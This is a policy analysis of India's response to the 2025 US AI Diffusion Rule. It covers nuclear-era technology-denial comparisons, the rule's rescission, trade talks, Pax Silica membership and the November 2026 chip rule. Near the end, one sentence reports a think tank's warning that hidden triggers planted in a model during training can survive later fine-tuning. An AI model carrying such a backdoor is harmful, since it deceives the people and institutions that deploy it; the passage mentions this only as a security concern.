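Dhruva Jaishankar's article shows that the language used for earlier technology denials had become separate from the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule. He described American controls on India since the 1970s as "discriminatory". But he left the rule off his list of remaining problems in July 2025, two months after Washington had dropped the chip caps. The list included rules that changed without notice, several departments with overlapping powers, American officials who still worried about India's ties with Russia and Iran, and inspections that India found intrusive.

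### Did denial make India stronger?

Chowdhry's advice depended on the claim that earlier denials had forced India to succeed. The Takshashila Institution published a study of this question in 2026, Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*. It sorts cases by how much of the supply chain the denying countries control and how well they cooperate. Goswami rates the nuclear controls high on both counts. American companies dominated the supercomputer market, but Washington acted mostly alone, so he thinks those controls were more fragile.

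A second grid classifies countries denied technology by their own research ability and their access to other partners. Goswami places India among those with strong research and other partners in the space case, and among those with strong research but few partners in the nuclear case. He concludes that India turned denial into a long-term advantage in both, but acknowledges drawbacks, including decades of delay, money taken from other development goals and, in space, reinventing things that foreign companies already sold.

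Some of his history is shaky, and the errors make denial look easier to get around than it was. He suggests that India benefited from Russian help while Russia was outside the suppliers' group, but the Soviet Union was one of the group's founders. He also treats Russia as an alternative partner for India's space programme without discussing its 1993 decision not to transfer the engine technology. And he dates the supercomputer restrictions to the 1998 tests, eleven years after India accepted the smaller Cray.

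The study's main text does not discuss India's second-tier placement, but its grids can be applied to it. The 2025 rule is most like the supercomputer case, because the United States wrote it alone and American firms dominated the supply of advanced AI chips. India had few other places to buy comparable chips, apart from China. That would make India's position closer to the slow and expensive nuclear path than to the space programme that Indians prefer to remember.

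The supercomputer case is not very encouraging for Chowdhry's plan. Goswami reports that under the National Supercomputing Mission, begun in 2015 partly because of past restrictions, India installed 37 machines with a combined speed of about 40 petaflops (40,000 trillion operations a second). About half their content was Indian. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 67 trillion operations a second on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use, so the 37 machines together had roughly the peak speed of 600 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single Indian company could have imported nearly three times that many H100s in a year without a licence.

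### How far the analogy holds

The nuclear rules and the chip rule both ranked India below America's allies, and they favored similar groups of countries. Of the 18 countries in tier one, all except Taiwan lie within the area that Singh described in 1998 as protected by nuclear powers. An Indian reader who remembered his essay could reasonably have thought that the same group of countries was now sharing out computing power.

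The Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and India was one of its main targets for decades. The AI Diffusion Rule was aimed mainly at China, and India was one of more than a hundred countries in the middle tier. The NPT recognised China as a nuclear power but not India, which Singh considered one of the worst features of the system. In 2025, however, China was in the bottom tier, so a government that regarded China as its main rival had some reason to like a rule that restricted China far more than India.

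The nuclear ranking was also much harder to change. India first tested in 1974, after the treaty's 1967 cutoff, and changing the treaty would have needed the agreement of countries that benefited from it. The chip caps ran only to the end of 2027, and Washington could have moved India to tier one by editing a list. Even so, CSIS pointed out that the rule gave tier-two countries a way to get more chips but no way to earn a place in tier one.

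The 2025 chip rule looks milder than the NPT, which India had refused to sign, because India was not asked to sign the rule or pressed to accept a permanent obligation. But the rule was also more one-sided, since the United States alone decided the terms and could enforce them through the companies that sold the chips, whether or not India agreed.

The biggest difference is that nuclear suppliers withheld entire categories of equipment, whereas the chip rule limited quantities and let India negotiate for a larger allowance.

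The smaller Cray is a much better precedent. In 1987 Washington limited its performance, attached security conditions and agreed to review the limit as technology advanced. In 2025 it limited total processing performance, required site reviews of approved companies and raised their allowances every quarter. The computer tiers of the 1990s are also closer to the AI Diffusion Rule than anything in the nuclear regime. Yet none of the three commentators who named particular technologies mentioned computers. The Cray story is less inspiring than that of the rockets or the reactors, because India accepted the smaller machine and kept importing processors.

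The comparison with the Cray is limited because the 2025 rule would have affected different buyers. The old controls mostly affected government laboratories and state agencies, which could spend decades developing a substitute at public expense. In 2025 the buyers with the most to lose were private companies such as Reliance and Yotta, which needed competitive chips within a year or two. This may be why Ashok Chandak, speaking for the chip industry, talked about delayed data centres rather than sovereignty.

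### Was this nuclear-era grievance?

India's reaction to the rule arguably drew on its experience of earlier technology denials. The idea of technology denial was familiar, and a veteran industrialist, a newspaper columnist, an economist and two think-tank analysts all used it. The call to build Indian chips followed the pattern of the nuclear and space programmes, and Ashwini Vaishnaw's plan for an Indian GPU appealed to the same wish for self-reliance. At least five of the nine Indian commentaries discussed in the previous section objected to the ranking or said it contradicted India's partnership with the United States. Singh had made the same kind of complaint about unequal treatment. Officials may also have felt the grievance but kept quiet while they negotiated.

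The evidence against is stronger. Only two of those nine commentaries, The Secretariat's essay and the article in India's World, clearly refer to past denials. Meghna Pradhan's brief for MP-IDSA does not, although a defence institute is where one would most expect the comparison. Shah's column reads almost like a rebuttal of the grievance, pointing out that India had built its software exports on Western technology while its suppliers were "navigating export controls in the US". He mentions nuclear weapons only for scale, noting that the biggest American computer used to develop them has 50,000 chips.

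Those who did use the history also disagreed about what to do. Chowdhry recommended self-reliance, Poch recommended a deal with Washington, and Sharma and Prasad recommended more foreign partners. If old resentment had been driving the reaction, their advice should have been more alike. More likely, most of them already had views about India's technology policy and used the history to argue for them.

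Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India offers a better explanation of the unease. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that India had joined the multilateral export-control groups because their rules did not single out any country, which suited its wish for strategic autonomy, and that it was uncomfortable with the newer American practice of keeping technology within a chosen set of countries. This objection applies to the AI Diffusion Rule without reference to Pokhran. It is not entirely consistent with India's record, however, because the 2008 exemption from the nuclear rules was made only for India.

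India's nuclear diplomacy may have influenced the remedy it sought for its second-tier placement more than how it talked about the placement. In its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, India has asked members to consider its qualifications alone, while Pakistan has argued for criteria that apply equally to every applicant. Asaduddin Owaisi took a similar approach to India's in July 2025, when he asked whether the government had tried to get India reclassified or exempted, but not whether it had objected to the tiers themselves.

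## Bargaining with Washington and the rescission of May 2025

Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Donald Trump at the White House on 13 February 2025, a month after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared. Their joint statement (PMIndia, 2025) launched the TRUST initiative ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"), with AI infrastructure as a "central pillar". By the end of the year, the two governments were to produce a roadmap identifying constraints on "financing, building, powering, and connecting large-scale U.S.-origin AI infrastructure in India".

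The statement mentions neither the rule nor its chip caps. The leaders came closest when they promised to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI", which they coupled with the controls needed to protect the technology. They also said their governments would "redouble efforts to address export controls", but as a general aim. Their list of constraints covered money, construction, electricity and connections, but not export licences, the one constraint Washington had just created. Modi may have raised the caps in private.

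The roadmap was due in December, too late for India to rely on it to deal with the caps, because exporters had to start complying with the rule on 15 May. The statement did at least give Indian negotiators something to cite. Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America later called its commitments "totally incongruent" with the rule (Bean, in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*). That is a little strong, since American cloud companies could still have put up to 7 percent of their AI computing power in India, and the leaders had themselves endorsed some controls. But it would have been odd for Washington to plan large-scale AI infrastructure in a country while capping the chips it could buy.

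### Carnegie India's agenda

On 10 April, Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment, held a "Track 1.5" meeting on how to carry out the AI part of TRUST. In such meetings, officials talk with outsiders without committing their governments. Officials from both countries attended, along with executives, lawyers and policy experts. The meeting took place during a summit that Carnegie India co-hosts with the Indian foreign ministry. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) published the conclusions on 22 April in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*.

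The diffusion rule came first on their list. They reported a predominant Indian view that the rule would make it harder for American companies to build AI infrastructure and develop models in India, and pointed out that both were goals of TRUST. This was a shrewd complaint because it presented the caps as an obstacle to American business and to a promise Trump had just made.

The American chip executive at this meeting expected India to exceed the cap soon, partly because newer chips would use it up faster. The executive estimated that about 17,000 of them would reach the cap. India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* later put the limit at about 20,000 B200s, closer to the 21,700 calculated from the rule's own unit.

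The executive's other reason was the 7 percent limit on each American cloud company's computing power in any one tier-two country, which could affect the plans of companies that already had a large presence in India. In January, Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) had predicted that cloud companies would use most of their tier-two allowance in three large markets, probably including India and Brazil. Even so, Brookings expected countries of that size would often want more computing power than the limits allowed.

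Microsoft, at least, was probably not close to the 7 percent limit in India. It had announced $3 billion of investment there in January and was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide that fiscal year. Even if it had spent the whole $3 billion in one year, India's share would have been under 4 percent. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, since it also covers land and buildings, but the limit looks more like a constraint on later growth than on the plans of early 2025.

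Chaudhuri and Mohanty recommended revising the rule rather than scrapping it. They accepted that its purpose, to stop chip trafficking and keep AI training out of adversaries' hands, "remains sound". They wanted the Trump administration to base the caps and country classification on population, scale of AI adoption and "friendliness" to the United States. They also wanted simpler requirements for companies, arguing that most of the relevant firms already had safeguards.

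Few countries would have gained more than India if the caps had taken population into account. The ordinary cap was the same for every tier-two country, so it allowed about 34 H100s per million people in India and more than 8,000 per million in Singapore. "Friendliness" was a riskier criterion for India because it was no clearer than the tests BIS had already used, and Washington would have judged whether India's trade with Russia was unfriendly.

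Much of the rest of the agenda concerned obstacles that India could remove itself, including unreliable power, slow approvals, taxes, telecom licensing and proposed rules on keeping data in the country. Participants also wanted a joint statement supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, and assurance that export controls would not apply to these models. The 2025 rule already exempted them, so the request concerned future rules.

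### Parity in the trade talks

In January, officials had planned to raise the rule through the national security adviser's office. By late April, technology access had also become part of the trade negotiations led by the commerce ministry. Unnamed sources told the news agency PTI that India was likely to ask for the same access to critical technologies as Australia, Britain and Japan, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may seek parity with US on tech access*. The sectors included AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology and telecom equipment. The ministry declined to comment.

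All three of those countries were in tier one, so parity on AI chips would have amounted to promotion, although PTI's report does not mention the diffusion rule. By 16 May, Al Jazeera's *Has India offered Trump zero tariffs?* reported that India had made the request, this time naming Britain and Japan. These reports are the best evidence that India asked for top-tier treatment, but they come from unnamed officials and describe a general request for parity in trade talks, not a formal request for reclassification under the rule. This may be why Jitin Prasada could avoid the subject in his July answer to Parliament.

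Ajay Srivastava, founder of the Indian trade research group GTRI, doubted that Washington would agree to full parity. He told PTI that American officials could point to India's own export controls, its cybersecurity standards and its military ties with Russia. They might instead offer licences for particular projects, trusted-partner programmes or wider exceptions for selected Indian companies. Most of these measures resembled what the diffusion rule already offered.

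Putting AI in the trade talks also meant that India might have to make concessions in other sectors in return. The same negotiations covered Indian shrimp and textiles, as well as American apples and electric vehicles. According to Al Jazeera, India had offered to ease its regulations on American aircraft, medical devices and other goods to make the deal more attractive.

At the end of April, three sources told Reuters that the Trump administration might abolish the tiers, which could make chips an even stronger bargaining tool in trade talks (Freifeld, in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*). Taipei Times (2025), carrying the same report, described the alternative as worldwide licensing combined with agreements between governments. India might therefore have left the second tier but still needed a licence for every large chip order, with Washington seeking concessions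 in return.

### American companies and the second tier

Microsoft lobbied openly for the administration to drop the tier-two caps but keep the security standards for data centres. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, which the company published on 27 February, its president, Brad Smith, listed nine "American friends" in tier two: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He argued that customers there no longer felt sure of getting enough computing power from American companies and would turn to China.

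In *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, Smith (2025) repeated the request and listed the same nine countries, including India, in the same order. In February he had used Poland as his example, having just announced a $700 million data-centre expansion there with the prime minister, Donald Tusk.

Smith's proposal would have helped Microsoft more than its Indian competitors. Microsoft already met strict American security standards, and without the percentage limits it could have built as much as it liked in India. Indian operators would also have been free of the limits, but they might still have had to go through an expensive process to prove that their data centres were secure.

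Nvidia had attacked the rule in January, when Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and praised the first Trump administration's approach. His statement did not name India or any other country that would have bought the chips. TechNet, a trade group for American technology companies, warned that countries such as India, Brazil, Israel, Iceland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would look for other suppliers.

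Senator Roger Wicker joined Senator Pete Ricketts and others in asking the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule before the May deadline (Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The senators complained that partners and allies like Israel were outside the top tier (Deccan Herald, *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule*, 2025).

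India had sympathisers among American policy experts, though not for a place in the top tier. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published the day Smith testified, argued for keeping country tiers but changing them. It proposed adding Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union, among others, to the top group. India would instead get a higher cap, because of its size and strategic importance, and could negotiate further increases.

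The Carnegie Endowment also wanted to cut the small-order allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, doubling each year for three years. Over the first three years, the allowance would have totalled 2,100 H100s per company, against 5,100 under the Biden rule. Indian start-ups and universities might have managed with the smaller allowance, but mid-sized cloud companies would have needed licences much sooner.

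### The announcement of 13 May

The Commerce Department announced the rescission two days before the compliance date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) states that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries", and the department said it would issue a replacement rule.

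On the same day, BIS issued three sets of guidance. It warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls and that letting American chips train Chinese AI models could have legal consequences, and it advised them to look out for signs of smuggling.

The third reason for the rescission resembles an Indian complaint, because Indian commentators had objected to the ranking as well as to the number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment named India and Israel among the partners that had objected to their exclusion from the top group, and American officials heard the Indian case at Carnegie India's meeting. But no American official has publicly said that this changed anyone's mind. The announcement does not mention India, and there is no public evidence that Indian pressure caused the decision or affected its timing.

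Other causes of the rescission are better documented. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip industry's trade body had campaigned against the rule for months, and had also given the first two of the department's three reasons. Even the complaint about rank had come from an American company, when Microsoft urged the administration in February to stop "relegating American friends and allies into a second tier". Republican senators wanted the rule gone, and Trump's officials had little attachment to a regulation that the Biden administration had issued a week before leaving office.

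The Gulf states also had more immediate business with Trump than India did. He toured the region in May 2025, and Bean reports that the United Arab Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027. The country caps would have made that impossible. India's objections probably added a little to the diplomatic case, but the rule would very likely have been rescinded even without them.

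### Relief in India

Indian cloud companies said little while the caps were pending but said more once they were rescinded. Piyush Somani, chief executive of the data-centre company ESDS, told India Business & Trade that India's demand for AI had grown more than fivefold in 18 months and that "we need immediate access to advanced chips to keep up". He also warned against relying too heavily on foreign cloud platforms. Somani's growth figure is hard to reconcile with the calm reaction in January, when officials and some analysts compared the cap with the government's first order of 10,000 chips.

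The same article reported that American chipmakers would now have to track every shipment, and that this worried the Indian industry. The BIS guidance only listed warning signs and recommended checks on customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, proposed mandatory location tracking.

The Takshashila Institution, whose analysts had mostly played down the caps, called the repeal a positive development for India's strategic autonomy, or its freedom to make its own choices without depending on a great power. It thought Indian companies could already have got all the chips they needed, so it saw the benefit as an end to quotas and requests for permission.

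The Takshashila Institution suggested that the Indian government reconsider its purchases of computing power, since companies could now buy chips freely. This conclusion is doubtful. If the caps had never threatened India's supply, their removal gave the government little reason to stop buying. The government was also subsidising chips to make them affordable for start-ups and researchers, which had nothing to do with American export rules. Takshashila itself expected export controls on AI chips to continue, and it objected to the Chip Security Act because the tracking requirement would raise costs and let Washington monitor chips in friendly countries.

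In *Trump's AI Gambit*, published in the magazine Swarajya, Tejashwini V (2025) also welcomed the repeal as good for India's strategic autonomy, in nearly the same words as Takshashila. She called India's place in tier two "both a practical hurdle and a symbolic slight", though she agreed that the cap had not constrained current demand. She saw an opportunity for India to build up its own AI industry, but thought Washington had set a precedent for restricting countries outside its closest circle. She was also more worried than Takshashila about chips that a foreign government could disable remotely.

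Her advice was confused. She told Indian companies to seek national validated end user (NVEU) approval, a special status for large buyers that existed only under the rule Washington had just stopped enforcing. She also wrongly expanded NVEU as "Non-Volatile Export Use". Although her article was about the framework's repeal, it said the framework was unlikely to change fundamentally under Trump. Parts of the article may date from before the announcement. Her broader point, that India would still need good relations with Washington to be sure of getting chips, was sensible.

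### A published cap or case-by-case approval

Some analysts worried that India might miss the predictability of a published rule. Under the diffusion rule, an Indian company that wanted 5,000 H100s could calculate that its order would use about a tenth of the country's cap, and BIS would presume approval if enough of the cap remained. If licences depended on a political deal instead, the company would have no such presumption, and Washington could delay its order over a dispute about tariffs or Russian oil.

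The Carnegie Endowment gave the fullest account of this danger. It warned that if Washington tried to negotiate chip access country by country, it would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions that its officials could not handle, and the resulting logjam could cut off exports by accident. It noted that the Biden administration had taken months to broker a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government. It also suggested that Washington might demand that India lower trade barriers, buy less Russian and more American oil and gas, and crack down on chip smuggling.

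In *From Diffusion to Discretion*, an analysis for the defence institute MP-IDSA, Meghna Pradhan wrote that the sudden repeal left both the United States and its customers in limbo. She thought a replacement without formal tiers would probably still have preconditions that would sort countries by their relations with Washington, its confidence in their monitoring of chips, and its wish to keep China out of their regions. India could then be in an unpublished second tier.

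The law firm Jenner & Block listed other possibilities in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, among them a stricter worldwide licensing system and an end to the exceptions for small orders. Either would have left many Indian buyers worse off than under the Biden rule.

There are good reasons not to miss the cap too much. Licences were to be granted first come, first served, so a company planning a data centre for 2027 could not have known whether any of the allowance would be left. Publishing the rule as a regulation did not make it stable either, since the government stopped enforcing it after four months.

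The largest Indian projects might also have done better from a political deal. Steptoe, another law firm, estimated in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that the chips an approved foreign company could hold in one country in 2027 would draw at most 0.2 gigawatts. Tejashwini V put Reliance's planned site at Jamnagar at 3 gigawatts, and even a one-gigawatt site would have been five times the limit. The Emirates' preliminary commitment for a single year was about ten times the number of H100s allowed under India's ordinary three-year cap. Smaller Indian cloud companies, which lacked Reliance's political weight, had more reason to prefer fixed rules.

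In the short run India did not need a deal. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, American exporters could ship AI chips to India without a licence, as they had before 2025. The Gulf states had been under licensing requirements since 2023, so India had freer access than they did after May 2025. But India's access depended on an instruction to enforcement officials that Washington could withdraw.

Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, said in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* in 2026 that existing trade seemed broadly normal. But companies had difficulty deciding whether to build a data centre in a country that Washington might restrict a month or a year later. Some were holding back investment for this reason, and others were hurrying to build before the rules changed.

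Washington came close to adopting the system Indian analysts had feared. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. By the time the Diffusion Rule was formally repealed that November, Indian buyers had spent 18 months not knowing whether they would need licences.

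## Joining US-led arrangements: the 2026 trade deal and Pax Silica

In February 2026, India accepted two American offers while the US Commerce Department was working on a worldwide chip rule that it soon withdrew. On 6 February the Indian and US governments announced a trade framework in which they promised to increase trade in AI chips. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on chip, mineral and AI supply chains that had started without it ten weeks earlier. Neither step changed India's legal access to chips, because American exporters could already ship them to India without a licence.

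### One sentence about chips

The trade framework, published by the White House as the *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), covers AI chips in one sentence, which says the two countries "will significantly increase trade in technology products, including Graphics Processing Units (GPUs)" and other data-centre goods. It gives no number of chips, no date and no promise about American licences. Just before this, it says India intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, precious metals, technology products and coking coal over five years, so the chips look like one more item for India to buy. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026) published the same wording.

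India agreed to end "restrictive import licensing procedures" that delayed or limited sales of American information technology. The framework would not remove any US licences. The two sides also agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment screening. In April 2025 India had reportedly wanted the same access to critical technology as Australia, Britain and Japan, but the framework does not grant this.

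Indian commentators nevertheless read the sentence on chips as good news. Business Today contrasted it with the time "when India was almost Tier-2" and said India now appeared to be on the trusted side of a divided supply chain. Manish Rawat, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, told the magazine that the deal suggested "policy stability, not a legally binding commitment". He also thought India had never been likely to face controls like China's.

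In the same article, Sunil Gupta, chief executive of Yotta, one of the large cloud companies that had taken no public position on the 2025 caps, said that India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year, worth about $2 billion. That is $80,000 to $100,000 per chip, well over twice what the Mumbai drug company's H100 servers cost per chip in 2024, so many of them were probably newer models or the figure included other equipment. If they were all B200s bought under ordinary licences, one year's imports would have roughly used up the 2025 rule's three-year cap for India. If they were all H100s, the cap would have lasted two years or a little more. In either case, the semiconductor executive who predicted in April 2025 that India would soon exceed the cap was more accurate than the analysts who expected no shortage.

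### What Pax Silica asks and offers

Pax Silica is based on a short declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full. The members say they want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and protect private investment from dumping and state-backed overcapacity. They intend to cooperate on investment security and coordinate how they enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technology. They also "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks", including data centres, that are free from the control of countries of concern. China is the obvious target, though the declaration does not name it.

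In return, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. This wording does not oblige anyone to ship anything. There are no quotas or licence exemptions, and no procedure for a member that cannot get chips. Members' obligations are just as loose, so joining requires little of them. Jeffrey Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, acknowledged criticism that the grouping was non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defended it.

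According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Singapore and Israel had been in tier two with India under the AI Diffusion Rule, but Washington had now placed them ahead of India. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories.

### India's absence in December 2025

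The opposition attacked the government over India's exclusion. According to a PTI report on Rediff, Jairam Ramesh, the Congress party's head of communications, noted that Narendra Modi had posted warmly about a telephone call with Donald Trump the day before. Ramesh blamed the exclusion on the sharp decline in relations between the two leaders since May. He wrote that joining "would have been to our advantage" and did not criticise Washington for forming an exclusive group.

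Swain pointed out in *Why India has no place in the ‘Pax Silica’ order* that some members were smaller than India, relied more on American security guarantees and had "no pretence to ‘strategic autonomy’". Analysts had given a similar explanation for the 18 countries in tier one, that Washington was rewarding alignment.

Takshashila Institution's *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025) saw "no cause for alarm just yet" in India's absence from the group, because nearly every leading chip-design company had a design centre in India, and eight chip-packaging plants and a commercial fabrication plant were under construction there. It recalled similar alarm in India over the Minerals Security Partnership, an earlier American-led group that India joined a year after its launch, and predicted that India would join Pax Silica too. India did so, after a much shorter wait.

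Takshashila's guess that India had probably declined to join until Washington dealt with its tariffs, which had reached 50 percent, is less convincing. In January the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would be invited, which suggests that Washington had not asked before. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, denied any connection with the trade talks. In IANS's *US says India remains 'key partner' despite not joining Pax Silica*, he said that the first group was limited to the "nucleus of semiconductor manufacturing", and named Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. His explanation does not fit the signatories very well either, since Australia, which makes few chips, signed at the launch and Taiwan and the Netherlands did not.

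India signed on to Pax Silica two weeks after the trade framework, which gives some support to a link between the two. But the date may be explained by New Delhi's AI summit in February, since Helberg had said in December that he would attend and hoped to agree on "tangible milestones" there.

### Why India joined

Indian officials presented the invitation as a promotion. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics ministry (MeitY), called it recognition of India as a trusted partner and said India was now at the high table on such issues, according to NDTV's *India Pax Silica Inclusion Reflects Strategic Trust*. After the signing, electronics minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said it was important "to position India as a trusted country" in the eyes of the whole world, the Free Press Journal reported.

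Vaishnaw also gave practical reasons for joining, none of them about importing AI chips. In News On AIR's *Electronics and IT Minister Says India-US Pax Silica Declaration Key* (2026), he said the coalition would help India build a complete semiconductor industry, from design to manufacturing. In May he told The Week (2026) that membership secured critical minerals for chipmaking and that India wanted no "single point of failure" in its supply chains.

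Ashok Chandak, the chip association's president and a critic of the 2025 caps, connected Pax Silica membership with computing power. In IANS's *Pax Silica a ‘Silicon Shield’ for India to protect its digital sovereignty*, he welcomed a system in which no single region could disrupt the world's supply of chips. He did not dwell on the fact that the United States ran the system and was the only country that had recently tried to ration India's chips.

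India also signed a separate AI statement with the United States on the day it joined Pax Silica. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the two sides say they intend "to cooperate on development and access to compute and processors for AI". Modi and Trump had agreed to much the same when they launched the TRUST initiative a year earlier, but the 2025 text paired access with controls to protect the technology. The new sentence omits those controls, which was a small gain for India on paper.

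C. Raja Mohan (2026) made the strongest claim in *India and the United States*, writing that Trump was reversing the tier system "by effectively upgrading India". He also wrote that tier two had capped India's chip imports, which it never did. India's standing had improved, but it could buy the same quantity of chips as the month before.

Konark Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) was more guarded. He called the change since the AI Diffusion Rule a "volte-face" and noted that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements "yet". He expected India to keep hedging against dependence on American technology, and thought that if it shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it had in its treatment of Huawei's telecoms equipment. He also wanted Washington to assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted.

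### San Francisco and the November chip rule

On 15 November 2026 India signed a second Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, all tier-one countries under the 2025 rule, had not yet signed, though Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that they were expected to.

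In the declaration, the signatories called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technology includes goods, software, know-how and manufacturing capacity that a hostile buyer or thief could use for military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) noted that the text gives no automatic access to controlled technology.

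India would have to do more to follow the enforcement clause than to follow anything in the February texts. In 2024, for example, a Mumbai company re-exported Nvidia servers to Russia, which Indian law allowed. If India took the clause seriously, it would have to decide whether to keep allowing such sales.

The next day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule that formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also used it to add licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also restored its older requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

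The day after Singapore signed a declaration on jointly protecting technology, it was on a list of diversion risks. Its founding membership of Pax Silica did not protect it from a new licence requirement, and India has no stronger guarantee.

India is not on the list, but part of the rule applies there too. Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count together towards this limit, which still applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The limit would have little effect on an Indian cloud company with few Chinese customers.

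There is no known Indian objection to the rule, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) covered it as a story about how Chinese laboratories get computing power through South-East Asia. The lack of protest is weak evidence of approval, because Indian ministers also said almost nothing in public about the 2025 rule, which did restrict India. Still, a government opposed to country tiers on principle would have had natural allies this time in Brazil and Indonesia, which are also members of the BRICS group of emerging economies.

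### Licences without published rules

India's better standing has not ended complaints about how Washington decides on export licences. An article in Just Security, written shortly after Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited New Delhi in 2026, objects that BIS reviews licences case by case without published criteria, and that one official, Jeffrey Kessler, largely controls the process personally. BIS had lost a fifth of its staff in a year, and approvals that once took weeks were taking months. Trump had also taken Nvidia's chief executive to China that month to negotiate chip sales, while Rubio brought India no such offer.

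According to the article, Indian defence-technology firms are responding by writing software that runs on older or locally made processors, which could make joint systems such as maritime drones harder to connect. The article is less reliable on AI chips, where it describes Indian firms as "starving for compute access" and stuck in a licensing queue. Indian buyers did not need licences for those chips at the time, and Gupta's import figures do not suggest a severe shortage. The complaint fits other sensitive goods better, since the problem with AI chips was uncertainty about the next rule.

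The Takshashila Institution's April 2026 paper *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* describes Washington's changing policy as "itself a strategic risk" for a country building AI over the long term. It therefore recommends that India secure computing power through Pax Silica, but warns that membership does not guarantee particular volumes or prices, so India should prioritize those terms in negotiations.

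For AI models, Takshashila recommends that India avoid relying on one partner and use American proprietary models, Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and Indian models such as Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model. It argues that a model with public weights can run on any suitable hardware, so India can use Chinese models without buying Chinese chips, and that more competition gives every supplier less power over India. It makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because hidden triggers planted during training can survive later adjustment. It also wants India to fund software that would let developers switch away from Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA.

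This combination is compatible with the wording of Pax Silica, whose pledge on trusted networks covers cables, data centres and communications systems but not openly published models. It may not stay compatible with what Washington wants from members. Takshashila advised India to be cautious about endorsing American efforts to deny China technology, and to refuse to join any coalition against open models. Seven months later India signed a declaration calling for stronger enforcement of technology controls, though none of its reported provisions restrict open models.

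### India's place or the tiers themselves

India's conduct in 2026 suggests that it objected much more to its own placement than to the tiers themselves. Ramesh complained that India had been left out of Pax Silica, and Krishnan welcomed its later inclusion. India could already buy AI chips freely, so the immediate gain from joining was mostly status, though help with minerals and factories might follow. India joined as soon as Washington asked, which qualifies Bhandari's 2025 observation that it disliked American efforts to keep technology within a chosen set of countries.

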